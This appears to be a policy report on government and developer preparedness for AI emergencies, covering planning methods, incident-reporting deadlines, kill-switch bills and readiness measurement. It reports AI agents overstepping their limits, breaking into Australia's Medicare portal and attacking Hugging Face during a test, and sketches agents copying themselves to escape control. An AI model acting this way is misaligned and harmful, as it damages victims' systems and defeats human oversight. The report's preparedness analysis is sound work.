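Jamie Bernardi and colleagues applied similar thinking to AI in their 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They consider this necessary because controlling who can build or obtain a capability gets harder as more developers acquire it.

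In Bernardi and colleagues' framework, society can avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it so that it causes no damage, or remedy the damage afterwards. For an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, the threat of prison might deter some attackers, quick software updates would block others, and hospitals with generators could keep working if an attack succeeded. They describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society assesses the risks, develops responses, puts them into practice and starts again. A society that can complete this cycle quickly is more resilient, even to dangers it did not foresee.

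Helen Toner of Georgetown University extended the idea in 2025, arguing that society has an "adaptation buffer" between when a capability first appears in the best models and when it becomes cheap and widespread. A government could use that time to fix vulnerable software, for example. But neither the framework nor the buffer is a guide to which abilities a government with a limited budget should fund first.

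### Choosing abilities for AI crises

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a method for making that choice. Like Bernardi, they assume that a government can identify the capabilities it needs more easily than it can compare risks accurately. They cite Britain's pandemic planning as a warning, and attribute its failure to not anticipating that people without symptoms would spread the virus. But Hallett lists widespread infection without symptoms in every influenza pandemic since 1918, so the planners' assumption that nobody could stop the spread explains the failure better.

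Mengesha and colleagues first collected scenarios for four kinds of danger: people losing control of AI, AI concentrating power in a few hands, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each danger, they chose three questions with two possible answers each and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether somebody intended the outcome, whether few or many people had access to the AI, and whether a person approved the decisive action. When several scenarios fitted one combination, the team kept the most severe one.

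This procedure is meant to stop planners from repeatedly imagining the same disaster. Of the 15 national planning scenarios the United States once used, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. The new procedure can still be biased, because someone has to choose the dangers and the questions, but other people can see those choices and object to them.

Next, the team listed 65 abilities, each combining an action with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for instance, together mean stopping people from using a model that is already in service. The raters then judge each ability in each scenario, writing down their reasons before giving a score:

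- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this ability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it?
- **Effectiveness:** would it achieve almost nothing, help partly or change the course of the crisis?
- **Side effects:** would it cost only money and effort, or would it also do significant or severe harm?

The first three, which the method calls gates, have yes-or-no answers, and the last two have three-point scales. The scales are coarse on purpose, because a few raters can agree on a rough order more reliably than on precise scores.

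Finally, a government chooses a decision rule, and each ability's score is the share of scenarios in which it satisfies that rule.

| Rule | The ability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it applies, helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive only | it changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
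| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and the response fails without it |
| Worst case | the same, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence |

Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, and almost all of them placed mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top. The exception was "decisive only", under which mobilising institutions scored 4% and cutting off deployed models came first with 32%. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that, if the agreement between most rules holds up, a government could start preparing before its ministers agree on how likely each danger is or how much risk to accept.

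The other four rules overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Anything that passes "do no harm" also passes "no-regret" if it applies at all, and anything that passes "worst case" also passes "load-bearing". Partial effectiveness is also enough to pass all four. The one rule that requires more changed the ranking. Coordination may also score well partly because it is so general that it helps a little in any crisis.

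The pilot also suggests that a ranking can mislead when a response needs many abilities at once. In some scenarios where people lose control of AI, 12 of the 13 abilities the team rated were necessary. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). A government that funded only the three top-ranked abilities would gain nothing in such a scenario. Biological scenarios needed far fewer abilities at once.

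These results are provisional, as Mengesha and colleagues say. They rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and did all the rating within their own team. They also assumed a generally competent government, so the ratings don't show what any particular country can do. The study is useful mainly as a demonstration of the method, and another team could easily get a different ranking.

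### A small example

The invented ratings below show how the method works. In each cell, the first number is effectiveness and the second is side effects, both from 1 (low) to 3 (high). A dash means the ability doesn't apply.

| Ability | Cyberattack on hospitals | Engineered virus | AI agents out of control | Run on the banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency coordination team | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
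| Power to shut off AI models | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | – |
| Vaccine factory on standby | – | 3, 1 | – | – |

Counting the scenarios in which each ability passes a rule gives these scores:

| Rule | Coordination team | Shut-off power | Vaccine factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret (effectiveness 2 or more, side effects 2 or less) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Decisive only (effectiveness 3, side effects 2 or less) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
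| Do no harm (effectiveness 2 or more, side effects 1) | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The coordination team ranks first under two of the rules and last under the third. It helps in every crisis but never decides the outcome, while the vaccine factory is decisive in one crisis and useless in the others.

Now suppose the government gives the engineered virus a 70% chance of being the next crisis and each of the others 10%. Under "decisive only", the vaccine factory's score rises to 70% and the shut-off power's score falls to 20%. Under "no-regret", the coordination team still scores 100%. The government can therefore justify the team without trusting the forecast, but its choice between the factory and the shut-off power depends on the forecast.

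Counting every scenario equally is also a kind of forecast, so the method isn't neutral even though it uses no probabilities. If someone added two more virus scenarios to the table, the vaccine factory would pass "decisive only" in three of six and overtake the shut-off power, although nothing about the world had changed. Planners should at least check whether they believe that equal weighting is right.

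### Deciding in advance when to act

The method helps planners choose which abilities to have, but not when to use them. They can decide when with a trigger, which is a condition agreed in advance that starts a planned response. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular measure if a particular condition occurs. Planners can use either one without predicting when the condition will occur.

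A good trigger names an observable event, who must respond, a deadline and a condition for returning to normal. An example is "If a developer learns that its agents have entered another organisation's computers, it tells that organisation within 24 hours and stops similar runs until an outside expert confirms that the route is closed." Under such a rule, Australia would have learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal in August 2026 instead of September. "If AI becomes dangerous, the government will take appropriate action" is a bad trigger because officials could argue for months about whether AI had become dangerous, and nobody would know what to do once they agreed.

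Someone must also have the authority to carry out the response. OpenAI's June alert warned about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, but it did not require anyone to stop the test.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reconsidering long timelines: AI completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Outsiders could test the first, but the second would be harder to use because people could dispute what "substantially" means and only the developers have the data. Developers' if-then commitments are also hard to verify. Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies publish different thresholds, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed one.

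Since most alarms about rare events are false, an early trigger should start a small, reversible step. Unusual illness in two cities might prompt a health ministry to call its laboratory staff back to work. Closing schools should require much stronger evidence, such as confirmed spread between people who had not travelled. If both steps had the same trigger, either schools would close too often or laboratory staff would return too late.

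### Did better-prepared countries do better in the pandemic?

The COVID-19 pandemic was the largest test of general preparedness. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on six subjects, including how well they can prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks, appeared in October 2019, weeks before the first known cases. It ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both then suffered very badly.

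Early studies were discouraging. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, found that countries' scores did not correlate with how quickly they detected the virus or how many people died. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that the index had failed most published tests, several of which found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

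Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the link between countries' preparedness scores and their Covid death rates depended heavily on the date. Among the larger EU countries and Britain, higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

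Poor data explain part of the puzzle. Countries with strong health systems record a larger share of their deaths, and their populations tend to be older, so more of the people who catch the virus die. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for these problems one after the other, comparing countries at similar incomes 300 days after each country's first case. For each additional 10% on the index, reported death rates were about 3% higher. After a correction for missing deaths, they were 7% lower, and after a further correction for age, 10% lower. Only the last result came close to ruling out chance, with a 95% range from no difference to 19% fewer deaths.

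*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) is the main study in the index's favour. It found that better-prepared countries generally had lower death rates. According to PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, the study covered 183 countries, adjusted for age and counted excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal number, whether or not a doctor had diagnosed COVID-19. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, but their adjustments are reasonable and independent studies have made similar ones.

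Preparedness itself may have saved lives, or rich countries may simply have had both higher preparedness scores and fewer deaths. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 countries with complete monthly death records. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. But when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the link weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies scored 58 on average and emerging ones 47. If advanced economies had fewer deaths for other reasons, such as better-funded hospitals, the two groups together would show a link even if the scores made no difference within either group.

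Preparedness may still have helped. Each group contained only a few dozen countries with fairly similar scores, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Jang and colleagues also used the 2021 edition of the index, whose scores were assigned during the pandemic. Only two of its six parts were clearly linked to fewer deaths in 2021: early detection, and "risk environment", which covers matters such as political stability and infrastructure. A ministry can improve early detection with better laboratories and surveillance, but the risk environment largely reflects how well a country is run, which no emergency plan can change in a few years.

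### What preparation is worth

The best-known estimate of the financial return on preparedness comes from the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra. In 2009 they combined records of natural disasters, federal spending and presidential elections in American counties. They compared the damage counties suffered after receiving different amounts of preparedness money, and estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. They also found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, which gives politicians who want to win the next election a reason to underspend on preparedness.

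The estimate has two weaknesses as a guide to preparing for AI crises. Counties did not receive the money at random, so those that applied for it may have been better run in other ways. Floods and storms also return to the same places, so engineers know roughly where to build barriers. If preparation for AI crises were only a tenth as productive, it would still return $1.50 on the dollar, but nobody has evidence that it would do even that well.

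Researchers know less about emergency exercises, in which people rehearse a crisis around a table or in the field. In 2017, Skryabina and colleagues reviewed the published studies of exercises for health emergencies. Participants usually said they had learned something and felt more confident, and exercises often exposed gaps in plans. But few studies followed participants into a real emergency, and feeling more confident doesn't show that someone will perform better. Hsu and colleagues reviewed disaster training for hospital staff in 2004 and also judged the evidence limited. A convincing trial would assign exercises to hospitals at random and compare how the hospitals handled real disasters, but it could take decades for enough disasters to occur.

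An exercise is also useful only if someone acts on its findings. In 2016, British officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS in Exercise Alice. The participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-monitoring for people exposed to the virus, a choice the government faced four years later. Hallett concluded that Britain had not learned enough from its exercises. She wants the government to hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publish the findings within three months, and within six months publish a plan for fixing the problems.

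### Plans that exist only on paper

The sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that many emergency plans are "fantasy documents". His examples included plans to clean up a huge oil spill off Alaska, evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident and protect Americans in a nuclear war. The organisations had almost no experience of such disasters, so they assumed that methods used in smaller ones would work. Clarke thought the plans mainly served to persuade the public, and sometimes the planners themselves, that the danger was under control.

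Britain offers a purer example than any of Clarke's. Between 2008 and 2019, the government repeatedly stated in its risk assessments that the health department had a national plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for the plan, the government could not produce one, and she was not satisfied that it had ever existed. The Welsh government indicated in its risk register that it had become better at limiting the effects of a pandemic. A senior official later admitted that this had probably given false reassurance.

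An organisation may honestly document a weakness and still not fix it. Northern Ireland's health department warned in its 2018/19 register that health and social care services might be unable to respond to an emergency, but it took too little action. The inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources.

A plan is more likely to work if it relies on people and equipment already in place, and if the people who will carry it out have tried it. It should name who is in charge. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance. They cite evidence that governments built their response networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, rather than beforehand. Hallett recommends "red teams", outsiders whose job is to find faults in a plan.

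In the talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, the machine learning researcher Tegan Maharaj (2025) identifies a hidden assumption behind off switches for AI. She argues that they won't work in practice unless people can manage without the AI. If a hospital depends on an AI system to schedule its operations and has no trained staff to take over, its managers will hesitate to switch the system off even if they suspect something is wrong. Maharaj offers no evidence that her proposals work, but a hospital could cheaply test whether it can manage without its AI system by scheduling operations by hand for a day.

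By the same standard, a matrix of capabilities could become a fantasy document. A rating of "deployable" is only an opinion until someone tries to deploy the capability. A government that fills in the matrix without checking its staff, legal powers and equipment would have a more sophisticated version of the Welsh register.

### How forecasts can still help

Forecasts are most useful for deciding how much to prepare and what to do first. If the chance of an engineered pandemic doubles, so does the expected value of a vaccine factory useful only in that pandemic, and a government can justify paying up to twice as much for it. General-purpose capacity, such as a coordination team, should also be larger if forecasters expect crises to cluster.

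Which measures should come first depends partly on how long each takes. If a deadly or very expensive AI event happens by 2050, the LEAP experts' dates imply about a one-in-four chance that a measure taking five years to build would be too late for the first such event. A government should therefore start its slow projects early and meanwhile do the quick things, such as agreeing who is in charge and exchanging telephone numbers with AI developers.

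Some measures can wait for evidence of harm. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments adjust workforce policies once they see AI displacing workers, but base safety measures on what AI systems become able to do. That makes sense because unemployment usually rises over months, which gives a ministry time to expand a retraining programme, whereas a virus can spread across a country before a new laboratory has hired its staff.

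Sarma and colleagues also point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular decision would change that chance. A health minister choosing between laboratories and a drug stockpile would learn more from two conditional forecasts of deaths, one for each purchase. Even rough forecasts could settle the choice if one death toll were several times the other.

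## How ready are governments and AI developers for an AI emergency?

Governments have done more to find out about AI emergencies than to prepare to stop them. By early December 2026, the European Union and California required developers to report some serious incidents, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other. But California and the US federal government had only proposals for the power to shut down dangerous models, and Britain was still working out how to respond to AI agents that get out of control.

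In an emergency, someone has to notice the problem, take charge, stop the harm, warn others and help victims recover. Early delays weaken every later step. For example, an official with the power to shut down a model can't use that power to stop an attack she doesn't know about.

### Noticing

Governments depend on developers to report most incidents, because private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems do and how they fail, as Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, points out. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Its Code of Practice, which they can follow to show compliance, sets deadlines. The table compares these with American rules and proposals. The last column applies each deadline to OpenAI's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, as if every rule had covered it. OpenAI had discovered the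 break-in by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September.

| Rule | Status | Deadline for a first report | Latest date in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 17 August |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 27 August |
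| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August |
| California's new recommendations | Proposed | 48 hours | 14 August |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal) | Bill in committee | 15 days | 27 August |

Any of these deadlines would have produced a report at least two weeks before Australia heard from OpenAI. But none would have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to discover the break-in, and the reports would have gone to a regulator, not to the victim.

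The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts as an incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare break-in hurt nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under that law.

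The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in response to the Hugging Face attack, two days after OpenAI admitted its role. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

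Near misses could provide earlier warnings. The British government is considering how to identify and report them, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The alert OpenAI's staff received two weeks before the Hugging Face attack would have been a good candidate for such a report. But a serious near miss could get lost among hundreds of trivial ones.

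No federal law specifically requires American developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities (Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Project Syndicate). In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety but does not require companies to notify a regulator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, but it is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

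Anthropic committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. These evaluators might hear of a problem before the company's lawyers have decided whether to report it, but they might also hesitate to upset the company. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, told California's senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. The experts who advised California therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

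Governments can also test models themselves. The American testing centre has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, Lee and Hedlin point out, while British developers released one.

### Taking charge

Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate American policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force, whose recommendations are due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. At its first meeting, it created committees on reporting and response, on critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Under its charter, the Force will also consider whether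 the law should require AI companies to report hacking and security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The Force is not a regulator, so someone else would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules. Informal authority can still work. Clayton says that after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, the government immediately told the company to help those affected and fix their systems. This approach works if the company cooperates and officials agree on what to do.

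It is less clear who would lead a larger response. If AI agents disabled software in hospitals across several states, the Department of Homeland Security, the health department, the FBI and Clayton's Force could all reasonably claim a role. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate investigations and prosecutions and act as the department's main contact with the Force. This should reduce confusion among prosecutors, but other people would have to restore the hospitals' computers.

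In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, while a taskforce under the prime minister leads wider work. The government concedes that such an incident could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies its systems were designed for. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as objecting that the October measures contain no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She adds that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, who are the likely victims.

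The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers broad powers to make temporary emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for instance by disrupting energy, money or communications. These regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. They could help the government keep British hospitals running, but they would have little effect on a model in an American data centre. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has warned that Britain increasingly depends on technology developed abroad.

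### Stopping the system

Shutting down a model requires a working off switch, someone with the legal power to order a shutdown, and a clear rule for when to use it. Developers can already stop models that run on their own servers, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Governments have less power over models. In June, American officials suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models but did not switch the models off.

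The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year for a company offering them to others. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine alone might not stop a determined company of that size from defying an order for a week.

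California's officials recommended a similar power in November. To use it, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. An order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The state legislature would first have to pass a law creating the power. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly from January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

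None of these proposals specifies what evidence would be enough to justify using emergency powers. The trade blog Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes this criticism of California's plan and of the SAFE AI Act, a federal outline that would let officials stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An official would have to interpret those words under pressure, including from the developer's lawyers.

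A calculation shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a one-day shutdown would cost a model's users $200 million and prevent an attack that would cause $10 billion in damage. On average, the shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 2%, but few courts would call a 2% chance compelling evidence. If slowing the model down cost $20 million and also prevented the attack, it would be worthwhile above 0.2%. The law could therefore allow brief and mild restrictions on weaker evidence, and require much stronger evidence for a long shutdown.

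The opposite risk is that governors or presidents use a vague emergency to take powers they should not have. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* notes that many American states define a disaster to include almost any man-made threat to life or property, and let the governor respond by suspending regulations and commandeering private property. It recommends objective triggers for emergency powers and limits on their scope and duration. During COVID-19, states settled such questions late. In 2021, more than a year into the pandemic, Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

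An off switch also can't stop a dangerous copy of a model running on computers the switch doesn't control. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. A thief who steals a model's weights can do the same. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommended having security for model weights in place before developers build powerful models, because the government could do much less after a theft.

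Officials could also check models for danger before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to create a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days, but ruled out compulsory licensing. A bill introduced in November would require reviews by the National Security Agency, to be completed within 30 days, or 60 with an extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Pre-release reviews would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either, because the main model had not reached the point of release.

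Congress may pass some of these bills in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. Given the majorities reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats would need roughly 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

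### Warning other countries

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, both governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that Washington wrote "SI" and Beijing wrote "AI". On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the two countries were still establishing the channel (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

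Lee and Hedlin argue that American and Chinese officials will have little to share through the channel, because companies in neither country currently give their governments the necessary information. Even if a hotline connects two officials within minutes, the American official's warning may be two weeks old if it depends on a company that is allowed 15 days to report. China's government has more control over its companies, but several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and none specialises in AI safety as the American and British testing bodies do.

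The United States and China may also have an unwritten agreement on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. An unwritten agreement is better than none, but a general could not use it to check whether a particular targeting system complied.

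Most countries are outside this arrangement, including Australia and India, where American developers' AI agents got into computer systems in 2026. California's law might not help them, because it lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't list foreign governments (text on CounselStack). The federal government would have to pass the warning on.

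Chatham House suggests preparing international agreements before a crisis, so that governments need only adapt and sign them. It cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A full draft was ready years before countries were willing to adopt it. An AI agreement could name the events that oblige a government to warn others, such as an AI system helping someone design a biological weapon. Chatham House also proposes teams of technical experts from allied countries who could help diagnose an incident, and thinks the international network of AI safety institutes is the best place to start.

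A draft treaty can become another plan that is never carried out. The Kigali case shows that a draft can save time once governments agree, but not that the draft led them to agree. The technical teams seem more useful in the short run because experts who have already worked together can share information without waiting for a treaty.

### Recovering

Victims need to repair their systems and find out what happened, and they may need compensation. Clayton says that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website, and California's attorney general is testing a similar claim in court against OpenAI. A lawsuit may eventually pay for the damage, but a town whose water company has lost its computers needs engineers the same day.

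In the United States, much of that help would come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises water companies, hospitals and local governments. Its existing work on ordinary cyberattacks would be useful whether or not AI caused the damage. In November, senators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency in their spending plan, and they want to protect its staffing. Representative Josh Gottheimer has urged Congress to check whether the agency has enough people.

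A shutdown can also harm customers who depend on the model, such as a bank that uses it to detect fraud. Bureau of AI advises companies to record how long it takes to disable each important AI system and what stops working as a result. Officials would need the same information to decide whether a shutdown would do more harm than the threat, but the proposals in California and Congress focus on developers and cover their customers much less.

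California's officials propose that the state's Office of Emergency Services investigate after every shutdown order, identify lessons and update its guidance. This would help most if the office also investigated cases where officials considered an order and decided against it, so that it could learn about missed shutdowns as well as unnecessary ones.

### Which gaps have closed since 2024?

Wasil and colleagues imagined three emergencies: people losing control of AI that speeds up AI research, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, some employees believe their company is about to endanger national security but don't know whom in government to contact. Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations to fill gaps like this. The table shows how far six of the ten had advanced by early December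 2026.

| Recommended in 2024 | Progress |
|---|---|
| A hotline staffed by AI security experts | The Super Intelligence Force is designing a process for reporting incidents |
| Auditors inside AI companies | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI, but not required by federal law |
| An AI emergency preparedness unit | The Force exists, but its main task is to make recommendations |
| Response plans with clear triggers | Bills and recommendations, with vague triggers |
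| Clear roles for each agency | Two task forces coordinate, but the leader of a response remains unclear |
| Fast communication with other countries | Agreed with China, but still being set up in November |

There has been some progress on every gap in the table, most of it since July, but none has fully closed. This pace is fast for government but slow compared with the incidents. The Hugging Face attack lasted three days, and the task force recommending how the government should respond to such attacks will report almost seven months later.

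Wasil and colleagues also recommended regular drills, which would show whether the new arrangements work. Chatham House reports that its exercises have pushed participants to think about the wider consequences of their choices, but this is little evidence of how quickly an agency could shut down a model. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports that its researchers on advanced AI repeatedly find that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

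### Can existing institutions cope?

Chatham House argues that governments in a crisis usually repurpose existing systems rather than create new ones. On this view, much of what an AI emergency requires already exists. Cyber agencies can isolate infected networks, and health ministries can trace an outbreak, without knowing whether AI was involved. In two British pilot projects, AI has helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. A government with limited money might do best to strengthen these services and add a few AI specialists.

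The argument is convincing for AI-assisted hacking and disease, because the damage takes a familiar form, but it is weaker for loss of control over an AI. An ordinary cyber team tries to remove an intruder and expects the company that made the software to help. If the intruder is an AI agent that copies itself to new servers and finds new weaknesses faster than the team can fix them, the team needs people who understand the model and can predict what it will do, and almost all of those people work for the developers.

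Concentration of power is a harder problem, because the people running the emergency response may be the threat. Suppose a president used AI to spy on opponents and replace disobedient officials. A law that let the president shut down AI models in an emergency would add to that power, for example by allowing the president to switch off systems that rivals and journalists relied on. The existing defences are courts, legislatures and independent states. They have dealt with over-powerful governments before, but often over months or years, and no cyber agency can replace them.

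The two views therefore fit different dangers, and a government could act on both. Expanding cyber and health services makes sense under either view. To prepare for loss of control, a government would also need technical staff who could intervene without relying on a developer. Guarding against concentration of power would require limits on emergency powers, such as expiry dates and fast judicial review. California's proposal includes judicial review, which is one reason to prefer it to an unchecked power.

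### Measuring readiness

The most detailed attempt to measure a country's readiness for AI risks is by Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They group indicators into three categories:

- **Vulnerability** covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** covers what a society can use immediately after a shock, such as medical stockpiles and teams that respond to cyberattacks.
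- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures, such as training more security experts or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, screening of purchases of dangerous materials, and the government's cybersecurity. About a year later, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal. The cybersecurity finding was a fair warning, but the breach is only weak support for the method, since an assessor could say the same about most governments' cybersecurity.

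Gandhi and colleagues did not try to calculate an overall score. They also found it hard to judge whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no defined ideal or comparable assessments of other countries. Many of the data were rankings, which show whether Australia is ahead of other countries but not whether any of them is prepared. Some of the proposed indicators are also indirect. For example, the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a website for sharing code, would stand in for the supply of cybersecurity professionals.

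A country's overall score would depend heavily on the weights given to its parts. Suppose country A scores 80 for coping and 40 for adaptation, and country B scores 55 and 70. With equal weights, B leads by 62.5 to 60. If coping counts for 60% of the total, A leads by 64 to 61. There have been no large AI emergencies, so researchers can't yet use them to test which weights produce scores that best predict harm.

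The framework's first version also omits loss of control and concentration of power, the dangers for which governments have the fewest institutions and procedures. Gandhi and colleagues recommend treating its results as preliminary input to planning. The framework can help a minister identify a missing stockpile or an untrained workforce, but it can't show whether two agencies would work together in an emergency.

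A timed drill could test how ready governments and AI developers are. An exercise director could give a developer's night staff a fictional report of escaped AI agents, then record how long it took staff to alert the government, officials to agree on who was in charge, and responders to stop a test system. If these steps took two hours, thirty hours and ten minutes respectively, the government would know that it needed a clearer chain of command more than a better way to shut systems down.

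## How can an organisation respond to repeated crises without being overwhelmed?

An organisation can get through repeated crises if it declines to respond to most of them, assigns each of the others to a small group with the authority to act, and keeps some staff free to help. It needs to arrange this in advance, because a team that copes well with four crises a year can fail at seven with little warning.

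### Why overload comes suddenly

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how this happens. In its simplest model, crises arrive at random and vary in length, and one team deals with them one at a time. Utilisation, u, is the share of the team's time that crises take up. If a crisis lasts d weeks on average, the average wait before the team can start on a new one is

wait = u/(1 − u) × d.

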